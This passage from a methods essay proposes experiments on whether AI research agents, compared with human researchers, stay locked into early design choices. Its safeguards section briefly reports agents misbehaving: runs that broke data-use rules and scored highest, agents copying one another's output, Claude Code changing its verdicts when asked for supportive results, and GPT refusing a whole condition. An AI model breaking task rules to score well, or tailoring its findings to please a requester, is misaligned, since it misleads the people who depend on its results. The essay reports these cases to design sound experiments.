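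The law of total variance splits total variance into the variance between states and the variance that remains among continuations of the same state. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) applies this law to each decision in a sequence.

Suppose eight saved states have four continuations each. The eight averages have a variance of 65, and continuations of the same state have an average variance of 20. An average of four continuations has a variance of 20/4 = 5 from noise alone, even when all four start from the same state. The variance between states is therefore about 65 − 5 = 60. The total variance is 60 + 20 = 80, and the share already fixed by the saved state is 60/80, or 75 percent.

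Eight states give only a rough estimate. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent interval runs from about 47 to 93 percent. With 20 states and the same variances, it would run from about 58 to 88 percent. Adding continuations per state would help less, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few states.

A choice between named methods has no variance in the ordinary sense, but the rate of disagreement can be used instead. Suppose two continuations of one state choose different methods 15 percent of the time, and continuations of different original runs do so 60 percent of the time. The share fixed is then 1 − 15/60, again 75 percent. Any of the usual distances between designs could replace the disagreement rate, though the result is then only an analogue of a share of variance.

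A high share isn't enough to establish path dependence, because the share always rises to 100 percent by the end of a run, when everything is fixed. The coin and the Pólya urn, in which drawing a ball adds another of the same color, show what else to look for.

| Share of final variance fixed by step 10 | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Share of heads from a fair coin | 10% | 1% |
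| Share of red in a Pólya urn | 85% | 83.5% |

The organizers should therefore also calculate the share for longer runs to see whether the influence of the same early step shrinks, as with the coin, or lasts, as with the urn.

The method can also isolate the last step of a study, when an agent reaches a verdict from the evidence it has collected. *Divergent Paths* (2026) had agents interview simulated patients, then sampled the final diagnosis ten more times from each completed interview. The ten diagnoses were all right or all wrong in only 40 to 61 percent of interviews for three of the models, compared with 95 percent for GPT-5.6-Terra. Two models could therefore have equally varied verdicts even if one varies mainly in how it conducts interviews and the other in how it interprets the same interview.

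### Why saved states don't identify the cause

Suppose the calculation gives 75 percent at the first saved point. By then, one run may have chosen exam scores, written 400 lines of code and had an encouraging first result, while another may differ in all three respects. Continuing from the two saved states shows that some difference between them matters, but not which one.

Restarting a run from more saved points narrows down when its outcome was decided, but may not identify a single decisive step. Shen and colleagues restarted 47 failed runs from many points. They ran eight continuations from each point, and up to 32 around the largest drop in the chance of success. In one run, that chance fell from 9 in 32 to zero after a search turned the agent toward the wrong part of the program. But in 30 of the 47 runs, no single drop accounted for as much as half the loss. In simulations based on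 their results, the full procedure found the exact step with the largest drop only 28 percent of the time.

Reading the records of a run is no substitute for an experiment. Four leading language models tried to identify the first mistake in each failed run. Shen and colleagues then tested steps the models had named, and at 67 percent of them the chance of success had not fallen. Two of the four models also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs.

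*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) warns that comparing one continuation of an agent's run with one alternative can't establish what caused a difference in outcome, because either might have ended differently on another try. In the paper's example, an agent read a test file and fixed a bug, while a continuation from the same point read the documentation instead and failed.

Evolutionary biologists solve the problem by building the missing combinations of mutations. If a population gained two mutations between two saved points, the biologists can create organisms with only one of them and restart evolution from there. The equivalent for a research run is to change one early choice and leave the rest unchanged.

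### Assigning the early choice at random

The organizers take 20 early workspaces from the first 100 runs, ten that compare different schools and ten that follow schools over time. Each includes a plan, some code and a first result. The organizers edit these into packages that are similar in length and quality and differ as little as possible apart from the design. If hardly any agent chose one of the designs, human researchers can write its packages. The organizers then randomly assign a package to each of 200 new agents, 100 per design, and let the agents keep or change anything in it.

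The experiment should use ten packages for each option, because a single package might contain an unusually good program or a misleading note. The work in each package should show which option was chosen, and the prompt should leave it out. An agent told to follow schools over time may keep doing so because of the instruction, even if its early work has little effect.

The main result is a gap: the percentage of agents that end by following schools over time after starting that way, minus the percentage that end that way after the other start. The organizers measure it at the normal computing budget and again at two and four times that budget. These invented figures show two possible outcomes:

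| Budget | Gap if the effect fades | Gap if it persists |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80 points | 80 points |
| Twice normal | 40 points | 72 points |
| Four times normal | 20 points | 70 points |

Agents that know their budget may plan differently for a long run. Cai and colleagues never told their agents how much budget was left. If the organizers also withhold this information, they can follow each run to the largest budget and record its design along the way.

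The packages should have roughly equal prospects. If one approach is much better, an agent that stays with it is making a good choice. The organizers can check this by having experts develop both approaches fully in the simulation.

Existing experiments with different starting points show why such care is needed. In *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (2026), researchers gave two agent systems the best human-designed program for a database task instead of a simple one. Compared with starting from the simple program, one system's average score rose slightly to 0.724, while the other's fell substantially to 0.689, so starting from a better program can produce a worse result. In *Agentic Optimization* (2026), a Qwen model searching for drug-like molecules used only one search algorithm when it started from scratch. When it was given known active molecules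 to start from, it chose a different algorithm in seven of ten runs. That change could be a sensible response to an easier problem. Neither experiment tracked its runs as the budget grew, so we don't know whether the effect of the starting point would fade.

Giving an agent any earlier work may also change how widely it searches. *When Context Hurts* (2026) finds that earlier work narrows the search when agents would otherwise explore freely, and widens it when they would otherwise all choose the same default. Comparing the two kinds of package removes most of this problem, since both groups receive earlier work. Comparing both groups with the first 100 runs, which received none, shows how large the effect is.

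The organizers should measure the gap in both scores and designs. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports that the viruses' history affected their genes but not their observable traits. Research runs that were given different designs could likewise keep them and still reach equal scores.

### What carries the effect

If the gap persists, the next question is whether the agent's conversation or its files maintain it. Cai and colleagues cleared the conversation and kept the files, which tests only half of this. A full test has four groups for each start. Halfway through the normal budget, the organizers clear the context, reset the workspace to its original empty state, do both or do neither. The gaps at the end might look like this:

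| | Workspace kept | Workspace reset |
|---|---|---|
| Context kept | 70 points | 15 points |
| Context cleared | 60 points | 0 points |

Here, clearing the conversation barely reduces the gap while resetting the files nearly removes it, so most of the effect comes from the files. Agents with neither the files nor the conversation have no record of which start they had, so a clear gap in the bottom right figure would mean that information had leaked.

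The effects of the files and the conversation may not be additive. If either is enough to keep an agent on its path, removing one will leave the gap at about 70 points, and only removing both will close it. Researchers who cleared only the conversation would then wrongly conclude that the history doesn't matter.

Files can also contain reasoning. A plan or a log of failed attempts may preserve an argument after the conversation is gone, so another group could be given the code and data without the notes. A fresh agent must also use part of its budget to work out what the files do. In one case that Graviet and Shah inspected, an agent that took over a half-finished task used about 190,000 tokens, while a successful attempt from scratch used about 90,000. The organizers should increase the budget to cover this reading, or agents may keep the old design only because they have too little budget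 left to replace it.

### Groups that can see one another's work

Research teams also read one another's results, so a design that takes an early lead could spread through a whole group. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this kind of spread with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They let visitors to a website listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. They ran the experiment twice, with 14,341 participants in total.

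Each time, they randomly assigned about 1,400 people to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the others among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where people also saw how many times earlier members of their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world, so all eight histories began from the same conditions.

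Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. Shares would differ somewhat even without social influence, so as a baseline they randomly split the independent group into two halves, each about the size of a world, and compared the halves. They repeated this 1,000 times. Market shares differed significantly more between worlds than between halves. The songs that the independent group liked best rarely did badly and those it liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

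The difference was larger in the second experiment, which listed songs by popularity instead of in random positions. This suggests that a more visible lead has a stronger effect, but participants weren't randomly assigned to the two experiments, and the share of women rose from 36 percent in the first to 74 percent in the second.

For research designs, the organizers could form eight groups of ten agents who work one after another and can read the designs that earlier members of their group posted. The 100 isolated runs provide the baseline. With only ten agents per group, groups can differ substantially by chance. If every agent independently picked one of two methods with equal probability, the shares in two groups would differ by about 18 percentage points on average. The observed difference has to be larger than that to suggest path dependence.

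This stage yields eight observations rather than 80 because agents in a group influence one another. Even agents that never communicate can be linked through shared equipment. *When, Which, and What to Fork* (2026) ran batches of agents on one server and counted each batch as a single observation because its agents shared a queue and a cache.

A follow-up to the music experiment, *Leading the Herd astray*, also assigned the early lead. Researchers inverted the true popularity of the songs for some of the 12,207 participants, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* explains how such a recovery can happen. Some people ignore the crowd and choose what is best, and their choices give later people a reason to do the same. To test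 whether groups of agents correct themselves this way, the organizers could show some groups a false record in which the less common design leads, then watch whether later members restore the original order.

### The human arm

Ninety researchers with suitable training would work alone for two days each. Thirty would receive a package that compares different schools, 30 would receive one that follows schools over time, and 30 would start from scratch. All 90 would get the same brief, points, data, software and library of papers as the agents.

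The human teams shouldn't use AI assistants in this part of the experiment, because a model's preferences could then enter their designs. A separate group with assistants would be worth adding, since many researchers now work that way. It is harder to make the time limits equivalent, because an agent may run hundreds of analyses in the time a person runs ten. The organizers could give the human and AI teams two days and the same maximum number of analyses, and record how much time and how many analyses each team used.

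Thirty of the researchers would do a second task some months later, to measure how much one person's answers vary. Repeating the school task would make their answers too similar, because they would remember their first attempt. A parallel task with the same structure, such as whether free breakfasts improve attendance, would reduce this problem but not remove it. Agents should do both tasks too, so that any difference between the tasks affects both groups. The organizers can then compare repeated runs of one model with repeated attempts by one person.

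Experimenters can run a limited version of the clearing test on people. They can give one researcher's files to another, which keeps the workspace but removes the first researcher's memory. They can also test the effect of memory without the workspace by taking the files away and asking the same researcher to start again.

### Sample sizes

With 100 agents per start and outcomes near an even split, the gap has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 20 points. With 30 people per start, the detectable gap rises to about 36 points. The gaps for agents and people would have to differ by about 41 points for the experiment to show that one group keeps to an early choice more strongly than the other. With so few people, the experiment can detect a large difference but can't rule out a moderate one. These figures assume that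 packages of the same kind have similar effects. If they don't, the experiment needs more packages as well as more runs.

For numerical outcomes, detecting a difference between two groups takes roughly 16/d² runs per group, where d is the difference in standard deviations. A difference of half a standard deviation takes about 63 runs per group. Comparisons with fewer runs can mislead. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) paired three coding agents with two models each and ran each of the six combinations 52 times on the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. Results typically varied more between runs of the same combination than between the averages of the six combinations, and comparisons based on three runs put the weaker combination ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. The researchers estimate that reliably detecting the differences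 between agents would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

### Safeguards

The organizers should publicly register their plan before the main experiment, including the early choice, the saved points, the budgets, the main measure of similarity and the rules for excluding runs. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) provides a template that also covers exact model versions, the full text of prompts and how many variants the researchers tried beforehand. Running another variant is easy, so researchers can keep trying them until a pattern appears. In a simulated study of whether models anchor on a number they have just seen, Vaccaro tried 2,430 combinations of settings, and the effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

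People who classify the designs shouldn't know whether a design came from an agent or a person, where it started from or how it scored. The organizers can remove names, dates and writing style by giving these people a standard description of each design. The experiment needs more than one measure of similarity, because reasonable measures can disagree. *RoboBuilder* (2026) grouped robot designs by appearance, by parts and by function. Agreement between the groupings was typically 0.65 to 0.80, on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

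Companies can change the models they host without notice. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed their model names and agent versions, but the software behind those names could still change. If all the runs from one starting point took place in March and the rest in April, an update between them could look like an effect of the starting point. Running all the conditions in random order over the same days prevents this. Using a downloaded model with fixed weights is safer still.

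Each run needs its own files and no access to other runs' output, since agents in Gao and Xiao's trials copied one another. Agents with web access may find a published answer, but without it they may miss recent methods that people know about. Giving both groups the same fixed library of papers is a reasonable compromise, and using simulated records ensures there is no published answer to find. The instructions should avoid favoring an answer, since a request for supportive results easily changed Claude Code's verdicts on immigration.

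Discarding failed runs can bias the result. Suppose 100 agents start with a design that follows schools over time, 60 keep it and 40 switch, and half of the 60 crash before the end. Among the 70 runs that finish, 57 percent have switched, although the true figure is 40 percent. Refusals cause the same problem. In *Agentic Optimization*, GPT refused every run that started from known active molecules but not every run without them, so its two starts could not be compared. The organizers should report every run, record the last design of those that crashed, and restart a run only under a rule they registered in advance.

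The organizers should count rule-breaking runs separately. In the flight-delay experiment, ten of 312 runs broke the rules on using data, and those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka checked every delivered program for violations, not only the suspicious ones. If the organizers did the same, they would not inspect unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones.

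### What each pattern would mean

The first three columns give the results of the repeated runs, the saved states and the assigned starts.

| Designs from one start | Variance fixed early | Gap as the budget grows | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Too little variance to tell | Closes | Runs converge from either start |
| Similar | Too little variance to tell | Persists | Path dependence, hidden because runs normally open the same way |
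| Different | Little | Closes | Ordinary variation from later choices |
| Different | Much | Persists | Path dependence, with the assigned choice as one cause |
| Different | Much | Closes | Another early event matters, or all early effects fade in longer runs |
| Different | Little | Persists | The choice has a lasting effect, but runs seldom differ on it early by themselves |
| Either | Any | Still shrinking at the largest budget | The effect lasts for a while, but nobody can say how long |

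In the fifth row, the organizers can separate the two explanations by repeating the saved-state calculation with larger budgets. If the early share stays high, they should assign a different choice and try again. "Persists" always means within the budgets tested, because a gap that holds at four times the normal budget could still close at forty times.

A second table compares agents with people.

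| Gap for agents | Gap for people | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Closes | Closes, on the same design | Both converge on one design whatever the start |
| Closes | Closes, on another design | Agents and people have different lasting preferences |
| Persists | Closes | Agents keep to early choices more than people do |
| Closes | Persists | People keep to early choices more than agents do |
| Persists | Persists | Whether their designs match may depend on where each began |

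In the second row, agents and people would reach different designs, but their starting points wouldn't explain the difference. Having agents start more like people typically do therefore wouldn't make them finish as people do. This result would be easy to mistake for path dependence because the two groups' final designs differ.

### What it would cost

The agent part of the school experiment requires the equivalent of about 1,540 full runs at the normal budget. The repeated runs account for 100 of these, and the 240 continuations from saved states are equivalent to another 160. Following 200 assigned starts to four times the normal budget adds 800, the clearing test adds 400, and the communicating groups add 80. Repeating part of the experiment on the parallel task or with other models would require more runs.

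Published costs per run differ so much that the total could be a few thousand dollars or more than a hundred thousand.

| Basis for the estimate | Cost per run | Cost of 1,540 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and Xiao's median for a first analysis of stock-market data | $3.17 | About $4,900 |
| The costliest run in a study of agents that discover statistical models | $33 | About $51,000 |
| Cai and colleagues' budget for a puzzle that took about 80 hours | $100 | About $154,000 |

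The middle figure comes from *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), which ran each combination of settings only once and gave cost as a reason. The school task is closest to the one Gao and Xiao used, so the lower end is more likely for a first experiment. The choice of agent software can affect the cost as much as the task does. With the same model, the flight-delay job cost 8 cents a run with one agent and $1.86 with another, mostly because the provider could reuse more of the first agent's earlier input.

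The human arm would take 180 working days for the main task and 60 for the repeats, a total of 240 days, or a little over one person-year. At $500 a day, that would cost $120,000. The arm would still be much smaller than the finance study with 164 human teams, which Gao and Xiao put at 343 researchers and 27 person-years of work, or about 17 working days per researcher.
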